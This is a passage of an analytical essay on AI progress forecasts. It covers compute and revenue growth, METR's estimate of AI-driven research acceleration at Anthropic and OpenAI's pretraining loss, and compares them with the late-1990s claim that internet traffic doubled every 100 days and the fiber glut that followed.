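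| Revenue grows about 1.5x a year | 2x | 14 | 42 | 21 |
| OpenAI spends $600 billion by 2030 | 1.9x | 15 | 46 | 25 |
| OpenAI spends $856 billion by 2030 | 2.1x | 13 | 38 | 17 |

OpenAI's own plans imply about as much of a slowdown as the case in which revenue disappoints. OpenAI needs revenue to grow only about 1.8x a year to reach $350 billion in 2030. A forecaster who assumes that compute will keep growing 4x a year therefore expects OpenAI to spend more than OpenAI itself expected in July. The revision from $600 billion to $856 billion moves the forecast date for one-month tasks eight months earlier.

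The delay also depends on the starting point. If the 80% time horizon is 2.5 hours, it has to double six times to reach one month, and halving compute growth delays that by 42 months. A faster trend shortens the delay. If the 50% time horizon now doubles every 3.5 months, halving compute growth delays one-month tasks at that reliability by only 10.5 months.

Compute growth would probably not halve at once, because lenders have already financed the next wave of data centers. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) finds that nearly $50 billion of debt finances a construction program that Anthropic announced when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Suppliers guaranteed most of the debt, but investors lent $4.5 billion without a supplier's guarantee, at 8.5% interest instead of 5.75%. If such projects keep compute growing at 4x for another year and growth halves after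 that, the delay in reaching one-month tasks at 50% reliability shrinks from 21 months to 9. At 80% reliability, the delay is still 30 months.

An error in the level of revenue affects the forecast much less than an error in its growth rate. If revenue is overstated by a constant 40% and compute still grows 4x a year, AI becomes able to do one-month tasks only about three months later than forecast.

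### If AI speeds up its own research

The main objection to the model is that it rules out a feedback loop that many forecasters consider the most important. If AI can do the work of AI researchers, it can find better algorithms, which make it a better researcher, and so on. In the model, better algorithms require more compute for experiments, so this loop can't take off without more chips. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this, and consider their forecast valid only if compute is the bottleneck in research, or only until AI's own contribution starts to outweigh it.

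That point may be close. Anthropic told investors it might "imminently" meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", according to Rijo.

The appendix that adds staff to the model gives a rough idea of how much AI would have to help. In that model, human labor makes up about two-thirds of the input to algorithmic research, and compute makes up one-third. If compute growth were halved from 4x a year, the research workforce would have to grow about 6.7x a year instead of 1.6x to compensate. No company could hire that fast, but AI agents might make up the difference. However, the agents would need chips to run on, which would leave fewer for the experiments they design.

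Thomas Kwa, who led the work that established the time horizon trend, has built a model that includes the feedback loop. METR published the model in February 2026 in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. It has eight parameters, while the AI Futures Project model it is based on has 33. It leaves out time horizon because Kwa suspects the measure is too poorly defined to show whether progress is accelerating.

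In Kwa's model, the fraction of AI research that AI can do rises with effective compute along an S-shaped curve. People do only the remaining tasks, so they can put twice as much effort into those when AI can do half of the work, and 100 times as much when it can do 99%. The extra effort speeds up the search for better algorithms, which raises effective compute and lets AI do still more. In the median result, AI becomes able to do 99% of AI research in late 2032.

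Kwa also assumes a rate of compute growth, which is 2.6x a year until 2029, 2x in 2030, and then falls gradually to 1.25x a year by 2058. This is slower than the roughly fourfold growth at OpenAI and Anthropic, but faster than OpenAI's July plan implies if its spending rises steadily. Kwa uses a single path for compute but a range for most other inputs, so the spread of results doesn't show what would happen if companies ran short of money.

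Slower compute growth would probably matter a good deal even if AI speeds up its own research, because Kwa gives compute 65–88% of the weight in producing research and labor only 12–35%. At the middle of each range, if AI goes from doing half of the research to doing 99% of it, people can put 50 times as much effort into each remaining task, but research speeds up only about 2.3-fold. About 3.3 times as much compute would have the same effect, and compute grows that much in 15 months at Kwa's growth rate.

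The two models also differ widely in how much labor contributes, which suggests that nobody has measured it well. If the two-thirds weight that Whitfill and colleagues use in their appendix is right, AI researchers could make up for much of a compute shortage. If Kwa's lower range is right, they could make up for less, and the simple rule that time horizon follows compute would be a better approximation.

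Kwa thinks that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless people deliberately slow AI down or progress hits a wall. Kwa defines a wall as growth in both compute and staff slowing around 2030 while companies find no new way to turn resources into better models. A revenue shortfall could easily cause the slowdown in compute and staff, since companies pay for both out of the same money. Researchers could still come up with new ideas, but they would have less compute to test them.

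## Revenue as a measure of progress toward automated coding

Whitfill and colleagues use money only to work out how much compute a company can buy. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Model, the larger model that Kwa simplified, has also used revenue to estimate how close AI is to doing a programmer's job. Its developers shortened their forecasts sharply in November, mostly because of evidence unrelated to revenue.

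### Three ways to place an Automated Coder

The model projects the leading company's effective compute. Predicting when an Automated Coder will arrive also requires an estimate of how much effective compute it would need, which can't be measured yet because nobody has built one.

Until August, Lifland and colleagues relied on METR's time horizons. They guessed what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, then calculated the effective compute that would produce it. But they admit that nobody knows how long a time horizon would be enough, or whether any finite one would be. Time horizons are also getting hard to measure. Todd estimated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's Mythos Preview had a 50% time horizon of about 40 hours, but METR's longest task took only 30 hours.

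The method they now prefer uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they extrapolate uplift minus 1. If that quantity doubles every D months, the wait is

D × log₂((uplift of an Automated Coder − 1) / (uplift today − 1)).

Kokotajlo's median guesses are an uplift of 2x today, a doubling time of 5 months, and 20x for an Automated Coder. Those values put an Automated Coder about 21 months away (5 × log₂(19)), in May 2028. The full model also accounts for AI speeding up research along the way, so its date is somewhat earlier.

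The other new method extrapolates the leading developer's revenue until it reaches the level that the authors think would go with an Automated Coder.

| Method | Where today's value comes from | What an Automated Coder would need |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | METR's tests | Unclear, perhaps no finite length |
| Coding uplift | Staff surveys, experiments and judgment | About 20x, in Kokotajlo's estimate |
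| Revenue | Company announcements, filings and leaks | A guess |

Each author weights the three methods separately, and uplift gets the most weight, so revenue must count for less than half of the total. If it counted for a quarter (an invented figure), a two-month error in the revenue method would move the average date by about two weeks. The authors disagree by far more than that. In August, Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030.

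### From revenue to a date

The revenue method uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single score for a model's ability, which combines dozens of benchmarks. AI Futures Project found that revenue had grown 10x for every 15 ECI points. If revenue is R today and an Automated Coder goes with revenue of T, the number of points still to gain is

15 × log₁₀(T/R).

In August the model put the leading AI at 161 points and its progress at 15 points a year. If T is $650 billion, ten times Anthropic's run rate at the end of July, AI would need 15 more points, which would take a year.

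The authors expected revenue to grow more slowly than this, at 5x to 7x a year, because they doubted that Anthropic could keep growing 10x a year. Revenue would then take 14 to 17 months to rise tenfold, and at the same rate of progress, ECI would rise 18 to 21 points in that time.

The guess at T matters most, and T must be very large for this method to agree with the others. Kokotajlo reported that all three methods gave about the same date, and the model's overall forecast was around December 2027. If Anthropic's revenue grew 5x to 7x a year, it would be roughly $550 billion to $870 billion by then. OpenAI expected only $350 billion in 2030.

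T could be much lower or higher. A company might build an Automated Coder and keep it for its own research, so revenue would still be low when it was built. Or customers might spend a trillion dollars a year on AI that is useful for many jobs but still needs human programmers to work alongside it.

### How far an error moves the date

The next table shows how far the revenue method's date would be too early for errors of different sizes. The ECI column uses the fitted relation of 10x per 15 points, and the other columns give months at three rates of revenue growth.

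| Error | ECI points | Months at 10x a year | Months at 7x | Months at 5x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue 10% too high | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Revenue 20% too high | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Revenue 40% too high | 2.2 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Threshold guessed at half its true value | 4.5 | 3.6 | 4.3 | 5.2 |
| Threshold guessed at a tenth of its true value | 15 | 12 | 14 | 17 |

Overstating revenue by 40%, as large as the gap between OpenAI's two figures, moves the forecast date by about two months. But if a forecaster set the revenue threshold by imagining an Automated Coder at a company "ten times the size of Anthropic today", the threshold is overstated by the same proportion and the date doesn't change.

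Misjudging growth shifts the forecast a little more. If revenue grows 5x a year and a forecaster thinks it grows 7x, a tenfold rise will seem three months closer than it is. Being wrong about the threshold by a factor of ten shifts the forecast by a year or more, and an error that large is plausible because nobody can observe the threshold.

### Whose revenue it is

AI Futures Project defines the method in terms of the leading AI developer. OpenAI led by reported revenue until the second quarter of 2026, and Anthropic led afterward. A revenue series that switches from OpenAI to Anthropic also switches from net to gross reporting, so part of its rise comes from the change in reporting. The next table shows how much this would affect a forecaster's estimate of growth from the start of 2026 to the end of July, with revenue in billions of dollars.

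| Accounting | OpenAI, start of 2026 | Anthropic, end of July | Growth per year | Months to rise tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As each company reports | 21 | 65 | 6.9x | 14 |
| Both net | 21 | 54–60 | 5.0–6.1x | 15–17 |
| Both gross | 29 | 65 | 4.0x | 20 |

The mixed series makes a tenfold rise look up to six months closer than a consistent series does. This effect is larger than the two months in the previous table because, over such a short period, the false jump also inflates the growth rate. When growth is measured from the start of 2024, the difference shrinks to about two months.

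However, the fitted relation appears to describe Anthropic alone, in which case it contains no false jump from such a switch. Revenue rises tenfold per 15 ECI points in the relation, which means tenfold a year if ECI rises 15 points a year. Anthropic grew that fast, but OpenAI grew only 3x to 4x a year, as Todd points out. A series that followed OpenAI and then switched to Anthropic would have grown 3.9x a year from the start of 2024, or tenfold per 26 points. The growing share of revenue that Anthropic's partners keep still slightly inflates the growth in the relation. If that share rose from 7.6% to 17% in a year, gross revenue growth of 10x would mean net revenue growth of 9x, and net revenue would take about half a month longer to rise tenfold.

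Using Anthropic's revenue throughout causes a different problem. Anthropic started 2024 with a run rate of perhaps $0.1 billion, and much of its growth since then came from catching up with OpenAI. A company can gain market share without the best AI getting any better. The choice between 15 and 26 points per tenfold rise in revenue moves the date by more than eight months, so it matters more than the accounting. The forecast's assumption of 5x to 7x growth corrects for much of the catch-up problem.

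### Prices, margins and chips

Todd calls revenue a favorite "benchmark" because it is the hardest to game. A developer can train a model to do well on a test, but persuading thousands of businesses to keep paying for something useless is much harder. Competition from free models should also hold prices below what the AI is worth to customers, so revenue is more likely to understate the AI's value than to exaggerate it.

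But revenue can rise without any improvement in the AI if a company raises its prices or uses more of its compute to serve customers. Suppose a developer has a million H100-equivalents, uses half of them to serve customers, and earns $24,000 a year from each of those. Its revenue is $12 billion. If it uses another 250,000 to serve customers and raises prices by 30%, its revenue rises to $23.4 billion. Under the fitted relation, this increase would correspond to 4.4 ECI points, or three and a half months of progress, although the model hasn't changed.

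The opposite error seems more likely as an Automated Coder gets close. A company with AI programmers nearly as good as its own staff would want to run many of them, which might leave fewer chips for serving customers. It might also delay selling its best model. Revenue would then grow slowly as the milestone approached. The authors tried to allow for such factors when choosing their growth rate, and they accept that revenue might not rise exponentially with ECI even if margins and the division of compute stayed the same.

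### How independent the methods are

Kokotajlo was struck that the three methods "independently" gave basically the same answer, and this made him slightly more confident in the forecast. Their agreement only partly justifies that added confidence.

The methods use different measurements. If Anthropic overstated its revenue, METR's test results would not change, and programmers who overrate themselves in a survey don't affect what customers pay.

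But each method only estimates how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. The same model then converts each estimate into a date, using the same assumptions about chips, staff and how much AI speeds up research. If compute grows more slowly than forecast, all three dates will be too early. The evidence also overlaps, because Anthropic's coding agents raised the company's revenue, its staff's reported uplift and the best time horizons within the same few months.

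Suppose the dates from three methods each have a typical error of 12 months. If the errors are independent, the average of the three dates has a typical error of about 7 months. If the errors have a correlation of 0.7, the average has a typical error of nearly 11 months, so the second and third methods add very little accuracy.

One person also chose the thresholds for all three methods. A modest change in the revenue threshold can bring that method into line with the others, even unintentionally. The authors say they might have been subconsciously biased toward confirming their existing views. They tried not to look at results while choosing parameters, but Lifland saw the simple uplift model's results before setting the uplift parameters. Kokotajlo also cited the grading of the 2025 scenario as a fourth method that agreed, but that grade is partly based on revenue too.

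The most heavily weighted method also has the worst data. The next table uses Kokotajlo's other two guesses and changes only today's uplift.

| Uplift today | Source | Months until 20x |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04x | Kokotajlo's approximate lower bound, from a METR experiment | 44 |
| 1.7x | Ryan Greenblatt's private estimate for AI research labor | 24 |
| 2x | Kokotajlo's median | 21 |
| 4x | Anthropic's staff survey of April 2026 | 13 |

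These readings span 31 months, far more than the difference made by any dispute about gross and net revenue. The growth rate is also uncertain. In Anthropic's surveys, uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, but the first figure is the median for a group chosen from heavy users of its coding agent, and the second is a geometric mean from a later survey. The two figures are measured differently, as net and gross revenue are.

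Surveys elsewhere suggest slower growth. METR (2026) asked people how much AI had raised the value of their work. They answered 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, so the gain (uplift minus 1) doubled about every seven months. With that doubling time, Kokotajlo's simple model would give a date of early 2029 instead of May 2028, although the value of someone's work is not the same as coding speed. The respondents expected uplift to reach only 2.5x by March 2027, a much slower rise.

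Counting code is an alternative to surveying programmers. In a July note, METR (2026) calculated that Anthropic's growing output of code was consistent with a speedup of more than 2x. But AI may write longer code for the same job, or code that nobody would have bothered to write before. Revenue is a less direct measure of coding ability than surveys or code, but it has a standard unit, the dollar.

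### The November update

Lifland and his coauthors published new forecasts on November 10, less than three months after the August ones. They concentrated on a harder milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, which is roughly an AI so capable that a company would rather keep it and fire all its human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. In August even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They now say they all expect it in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development.

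The biggest reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, and found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

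Adding 80% of the extra 0.9 to a baseline of 1 gives 1.72, which fits the AI Futures Project's estimate that AI now makes progress 1.7 times as fast. The chance of so large a speedup by November was less than 4% in even the most aggressive version of the project's August model.

The authors then tried several new ways to date the Superhuman AI Researcher:

| Method | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's research taste, its skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
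| Extend the speedup that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speedup from each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson in which software progress feeds on itself | Sometime in 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model runs that match METR's 2026 estimate | February 2027 |

None of these methods extrapolates revenue. The last one keeps the old model's parameters, so the August revenue guesses may still influence it slightly. But matching METR's estimate determines nearly all of its result, and a forecaster who discarded the revenue data would get almost the same answer. The agreement among the new methods is again somewhat suspect, since most of them rely on information from a single company.

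*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger speedup in research labor. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast. If labor and experiments matter equally in finding better algorithms, labor must speed up by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times. Ideas also get harder to find, which raises the necessary speedup to around 10x. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12x.

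That is hard to reconcile with the August forecast. Going from Kokotajlo's 2x to 10x should have taken about 16 months at a doubling time of five months. Labor uplift differs slightly from coding uplift, but probably not enough to explain the gap. Either the August estimate was far too low or the November one is too high. Programmers in an earlier METR study greatly overestimated how much AI helped them, so the staff's estimate of 12x is weak support for Cotra's 10x.

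### Doubts about METR's estimate

Outsiders can't check most of METR's case. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not public, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. It said it wanted to keep confidential information from helping other developers. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) notes that METR takes no payment for such work and that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at the time. A company in that position might welcome a report that its progress had doubled, but Anthropic had less control over METR's conclusions than over the evidence METR could publish.

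The public number also depends on analytic choices. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports a range of 1.1x to 2.9x across these choices, and only 1.4x when METR included models from other companies. Anthropic may have started from an unusually slow trend, or its models may score lower on benchmarks than their real ability would suggest.

The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), suggests that the same improvement in training may have reached Anthropic later than OpenAI. Epoch AI found that the best ECI scores began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. That acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models did not speed up in this way until late 2025, when their rate of progress also roughly doubled.

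This is a strong objection to the claim that AI caused the speedup, and METR itself thinks other factors influenced its start. It would also explain why the estimate drops to 1.4x when other companies are included. The cause matters because progress would settle at a new steady pace after a one-off improvement, but could keep accelerating if AI speeds up its own development. The November forecast doesn't depend entirely on such acceleration, because the research-taste method assumes no further acceleration and still predicts a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027.

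Anthropic's progress might also have been a single jump when it built Mythos, a much larger model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that public models alone would fit this explanation, but that the unreleased models in METR's graph do not. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the graph and found that a jump followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate fits quite well. That acceleration would be smaller than METR's but still substantial.

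### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Two weeks after the November forecasts, OpenAI published data that seemed to support them. During pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and its loss measures how badly it does so. The data gave the pretraining loss of 13 models on a sample of OpenAI's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. In their fit, loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

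A sevenfold speedup on this measure does not mean that overall progress sped up as much. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses even though OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later stages of training, which loss leaves out. Kaplan (2026) gave the same warning in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* when Anthropic published its own loss curve in December. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into pieces during the period, which might affect the comparison, and it admits that its test sample is small.

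The sudden drop may also have a fairly ordinary cause. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research at once. Brockman described the model that OpenAI finished around March 2026 in much the same way. If that is right, the steep part of the curve reflects a backlog of research, and the curve should flatten once that backlog is used up.

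Two broader measures of capability, the ECI and METR's own index, show no break in trend like the one in OpenAI's loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a METR note with a tentative explanation: models differ in how much they gain from producing longer outputs. Loss measures how well a model predicts one piece of text at a time, so it would miss that difference.

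### Revenue against the new evidence

Revenue now counts for less as evidence in these forecasts, but it still provides a check that doesn't depend on redacted data. If Anthropic's models now gain ECI points 1.9 times as fast as the August model assumed, they gain about 28 a year. Under the fitted relation, revenue should then grow about 80-fold in a year. Even the 1.4x estimate, which includes other companies' models, implies 25-fold growth. Anthropic's recognized revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 12 times its level a year earlier.

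The gap has widened since the summer. Between the end of July and the end of October, Anthropic's run rate grew at an annual pace of 2.4x. OpenAI's run rate doubled between February and November, an annual pace of about 2.5x. Its pretraining loss was falling fastest in that period, but its run rate grew more slowly than in earlier years.

Progress may have sped up less than METR thinks, or revenue may no longer keep pace with capability because the companies are short of chips and do much of their research with models they haven't released. Anthropic's expensive short-term rentals and METR's data on internal models both support the second explanation, but they don't show how much of the gap it explains. Accounting cannot explain the gap, since Anthropic would have to be reporting less than a sixth of its true revenue to match the 80-fold figure.

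## The claim that internet traffic doubled every 100 days

In the late 1990s, telecom companies, stock analysts and the US government repeated the claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. More than a dozen companies built fiber-optic networks to carry the expected traffic. AT&T researchers Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko showed in 1998 that traffic was doubling only about once a year, but few people listened. The outcome of this forecast is known, unlike that of the AI forecasts. Most of the fiber sat unused, and many of its owners went bankrupt.

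### One company's figure

The claim came from UUNET, a subsidiary of the telecom company WorldCom. UUNET ran one of the largest internet backbones, the long-distance networks that connect smaller ones. Laser Focus World's *an unsolved mystery* cites an industry study that traced the claim to a February 1997 WorldCom press release. Dreazen's *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut* instead begins its account with a 1997 white paper from the software company Inktomi that gave the estimate and quoted UUNET's chief scientist, Mike O'Dell.

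In April 1998 the US Commerce Department published the claim twice in one report. *The Emerging Digital Economy* (Margherio, Henry and colleagues) attributed it to UUNET in one chapter but stated it as fact in the introduction. The endnotes for both passages lead to Inktomi's white paper. The Associated Press then reported that "the government said" traffic was doubling at this rate, although the government had not measured the traffic itself.

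Other figures from Margherio and colleagues should have raised doubts about the claim. The number of internet users grew about 2.5-fold during 1997. Traffic that doubles every 100 days grows about 12.5-fold in a year, so the average user would have had to generate about five times as much traffic as a year earlier.

People familiar with UUNET told Dreazen that the company routinely counted the capacity of its lines as traffic. WorldCom replied that the number had always meant capacity and that it had not intended to mislead anyone. Odlyzko agreed in *off-topic* (2010), a message to a mailing list of network engineers, that nearly all the company's claims from 1998 to 2000 seemed to be about capacity. At the end of 2000, O'Dell wrote that traffic was doubling every year while capacity grew eightfold. But months earlier, UUNET's chief operating officer had told the Washington Post that internet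 "usage" had doubled every three months for five years.

The claim was doubtful even for capacity. Odlyzko's *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth* reproduces O'Dell's figures for UUNET's US network, which grew from 5,281 OC12-miles in mid-1997 to 268,794 in mid-1999, doubling every 129 days. An OC12-mile is one mile of line that carries 622 megabits a second, so longer routes raise the count as well as faster ones. Odlyzko's *Internet growth myths* reports that in March 2001 UUNET claimed on its website to have enough OC12-miles to circle the Earth ten times. That is about 250,000, less than O'Dell's figure for almost two years earlier, though the web page may have been out of date.

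### How Coffman and Odlyzko measured traffic

The first published correction, *The size and growth rate of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, October 1998), put traffic growth at about 100% a year.

Until the end of 1994, anyone could look up the answer, because the US National Science Foundation funded the main backbone and published its traffic. Private companies then took over, and most kept their statistics secret. Coffman and Odlyzko had to estimate the total from limited evidence, including records from universities and research networks. Coffman and Odlyzko (2001), in *Growth of the Internet*, give these figures for US backbones:

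| December | Terabytes per month | Source | Growth per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 1.0 | Measured | |
| 1994 | 16.3 | Measured | 2.0x |
| 1996 | 1,500 | Estimated | 9.6x |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | Estimated | 1.9–2.2x |

From the end of 1994 to the end of 1996, traffic doubled about every 112 days, so UUNET's figure was nearly right for those two years. Web browsers and flat-rate pricing had just brought the public online. After 1996, growth returned to its earlier rate.

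Individual networks show how easily people could mistake capacity for traffic. Odlyzko's *Internet growth* reports that traffic on the Swiss research network's link to the US grew 88% a year from May 1996 to February 2001, while capacity grew 165% a year. Anyone who read capacity as traffic would have overestimated total growth fivefold. When the British academic network doubled its transatlantic capacity in May 1998, it announced that afternoon use had already exceeded 80 of the new 90 megabits a second, but its records show that daily traffic rose by less than a third.

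The estimates after 1994 are rough. Coffman and Odlyzko use "doubling" for any growth between 70% and 150% a year, and academic networks may not be typical of the commercial internet. But the popular claim was wrong by far more than this uncertainty. If traffic had doubled every three months from the end of 1994, it would have reached 250 million terabytes a month by the end of 2000. The roughly 150 million American users would each have had to average 5 megabits a second, day and night, when most had modems that could carry at most 28 kilobits a second.

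Other estimates were also far lower. The consulting firm RHK thought traffic was tripling each year, and a study by J. P. Morgan and McKinsey found annual growth close to 100%, though it relied partly on Coffman and Odlyzko's work. Vint Cerf, an internet pioneer who was then a senior vice president at WorldCom, later told Dreazen that traffic growth "was never close to 1,000% per year".

### From growth rate to fiber

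A year contains 3.65 periods of 100 days, and 2^3.65 is about 12.5. The next table compares that growth with annual doubling.

| Years ahead | Doubling every 100 days | Doubling every year | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5x | 2x | 6.3x |
| 2 | 158x | 4x | 39x |
| 3 | 1,980x | 8x | 247x |
| 4 | 24,800x | 16x | 1,550x |

This error is in the growth rate, so it compounds. If UUNET had reported twice its true traffic every year, a three-year forecast would have been twice the actual figure instead of 247 times.

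Odlyzko identifies two mistakes in the telecom companies' plans: they assumed astronomical growth for the internet, then applied it to the whole long-distance network. At the end of 1997, the internet used only about 10% of that network's bandwidth. Telephone calls used 45% and were growing 10% a year, while private business lines and similar services used the other 45% and were growing 40% a year. Over four years, total demand would therefore multiply by

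0.45 × 1.1⁴ + 0.45 × 1.4⁴ + 0.10 × 2⁴ = 4.0,

which matches Odlyzko's estimate of actual growth through 2001. With the internet growing 12.5x a year instead, the same sum comes to about 2,500.

Meanwhile, companies increased the miles of long-distance fiber in the US fivefold. Better equipment, which sends many colors of light through one fiber, multiplied what each fiber could carry by 100. Potential capacity therefore grew about 500-fold, 125 times as much as demand. A planner who believed UUNET's figure would still have expected a severe shortage.

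Companies and analysts used the claim this way. In late 2000, James Crowe, the head of the network company Level 3, cited it to financial analysts as proof that the supply of fiber could not meet demand in the next few years. Jack Grubman, an analyst at the investment bank Salomon Smith Barney, had recommended Level 3 in 1998 by comparing bandwidth to an attic that always fills up.

The false growth rate doesn't explain the whole glut. The better equipment alone could have raised capacity 100-fold, far more than demand required. Five times as much fiber with the old equipment would have exceeded demand only slightly.

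Global Crossing, a builder of undersea cables, also went bankrupt, although its forecast of demand was about right. It expected traffic only to double each year, while WorldCom claimed tenfold annual growth, according to slides Odlyzko later prepared. But rivals that expected much more demand than Global Crossing did were also laying cable.

### Why the claim survived its correction

The claim was still widely used two years after Coffman and Odlyzko published. Reed Hundt, a former chairman of the US telecom regulator, wrote in 2000 that data traffic doubled every 90 days in 1999. In March 2000, the chairman of the London Internet Exchange said the exchange's traffic was doubling about every 100 days, although its own statistics showed a doubling time of 180 to 230 days.

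In 2010, Andrew Odlyzko asked network engineers what they had thought of the claim. Those at large, established networks had been sure by the late 1990s that it was false, because they could see how much traffic UUNET exchanged with them and what equipment it was buying. They didn't say so publicly, some out of loyalty to a small profession. Genuity, a large internet provider, decided that disputing the figure would make the company look as if it was losing market share. Newcomers at small companies were more inclined to believe the claim, since their own traffic sometimes grew very rapidly.

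The claim was also useful inside companies. In late 2000, AT&T's internet unit was telling customers that internet traffic grew tenfold a year, apparently unaware that AT&T's own researchers had found otherwise. At that rate, AT&T would have been losing market share, since its own internet traffic was growing about fourfold a year. In fact, total traffic was growing more slowly than AT&T's, so the company was gaining share rapidly. When Odlyzko explained this to the unit's managers and engineers, many seemed disappointed. They had been using the supposed loss of market share to get more money from headquarters.

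### What happened to the spare capacity

By 2002, only 2.7% of the installed fiber in the US was in use, according to an estimate that Dreazen cites from the research firm TeleGeography. This figure exaggerates the waste, because carriers lay spare fiber on purpose and add the expensive optical equipment later, as they need it. Most of the cost of a cable route is in digging the trench and buying the right to cross the land, Laser Focus World explains, so it makes sense to lay plenty of fiber at once. Still, an RHK analyst estimated that traffic filled only 5 to 15% of the internet backbone capacity that was fully equipped.

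Bandwidth prices fell by an average of 65% a year for two years, or 88% in total. The company 360networks spent $850 million on a transatlantic cable that sold for $18 million, according to slides from the University of Minnesota (2005). The equipment already installed on that cable could carry 2.7 times the average internet traffic across the Atlantic.

Most of the long-distance data carriers filed for bankruptcy. Level 3 survived, though its shares lost more than 95% of their value, and it used $500 million from a group led by Warren Buffett to start buying weaker rivals. Dreazen expected carriers that emerged from bankruptcy without debts to undercut the rest and possibly cause more failures. Even so, equipment makers were still predicting a shortage that May, according to *Is too much fiber not enough?* (Hardy, 2002).

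### How far AI resembles the fiber boom

UUNET confused capacity with traffic, and forecasters make a similar mistake when they count every request for a grid connection as demand from AI users.

Important growth rates still come from private data, including METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is progressing. METR's staff saw the data and published their doubts, whereas the Commerce Department relied on a white paper that quoted the company that made the traffic claim.

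The internet's growth spurt of 1995–96 is a warning against extrapolating the AI revenue surge of 2026. If a forecaster assumed that the surge's rate of 7.5x a year would last three years, but growth fell back to 3x a year, the forecast would be about 16 times too high. That error is much smaller than the 247-fold error for internet traffic. Most AI forecasters also expect growth to slow, unlike the telecom companies' planners.

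Revenue is a better measure of demand than traffic because someone has to pay. In 2000, US internet backbones carried at least 13 times as much data as mobile phones, but mobile phone companies earned about twice as much money. Revenue could also have shown that the claim was false. WorldCom's sales of internet connections to businesses rose from $1.6 billion in 1999 to $2.5 billion in 2000. If those customers' traffic had doubled every 100 days, it would have grown 12.5x in a year, and the price per unit of data would have had to fall by 88%, as much as it fell in two years of the later glut.

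Anthropic's filings provide a similar check on its reported run rate, but filings can be false. WorldCom's filed accounts turned out to be fraudulent, though that fraud was separate from the traffic claim. OpenAI's figures still come mostly from leaks.

Spare AI chips would be a more expensive mistake than spare fiber. A telecom company could leave cheap fiber dark for years and put off buying the costly equipment needed to use it. In Epoch AI's projection for 2030, chips make up about half the cost of a data center. If they last four years, each idle year wastes a quarter of their life. An AI glut would therefore probably end sooner than the fiber glut, but leave less of value behind. As with fiber, better technology could cause a glut without overbuilding. If better algorithms cut the compute per task faster than customers' use of AI grew, companies would need fewer chips.

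Evidence from 2026 so far points to a shortage of computing power. Chip rental prices have risen, and Anthropic has paid extra for capacity at short notice. Bandwidth prices collapsed during the fiber glut, so AI companies are not in the same position now. But some signs point to weaker demand, including OpenAI's flat sales in the autumn and Goldman Sachs' warning about data-center occupancy.

The internet had a real shortage before its glut. Engineers told Odlyzko that traffic growth slowed in 1997 partly because manufacturers could not supply enough suitable equipment. Networks then expanded rapidly in 1997 and 1998, which made UUNET's claim more believable. Five years after the shortage, nearly all the fiber was unused. Similarly, high rental prices for AI chips in 2026 are good evidence that customers will use the chips arriving in the next few months, but weak evidence that they will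 use the capacity AI companies have ordered for 2030.
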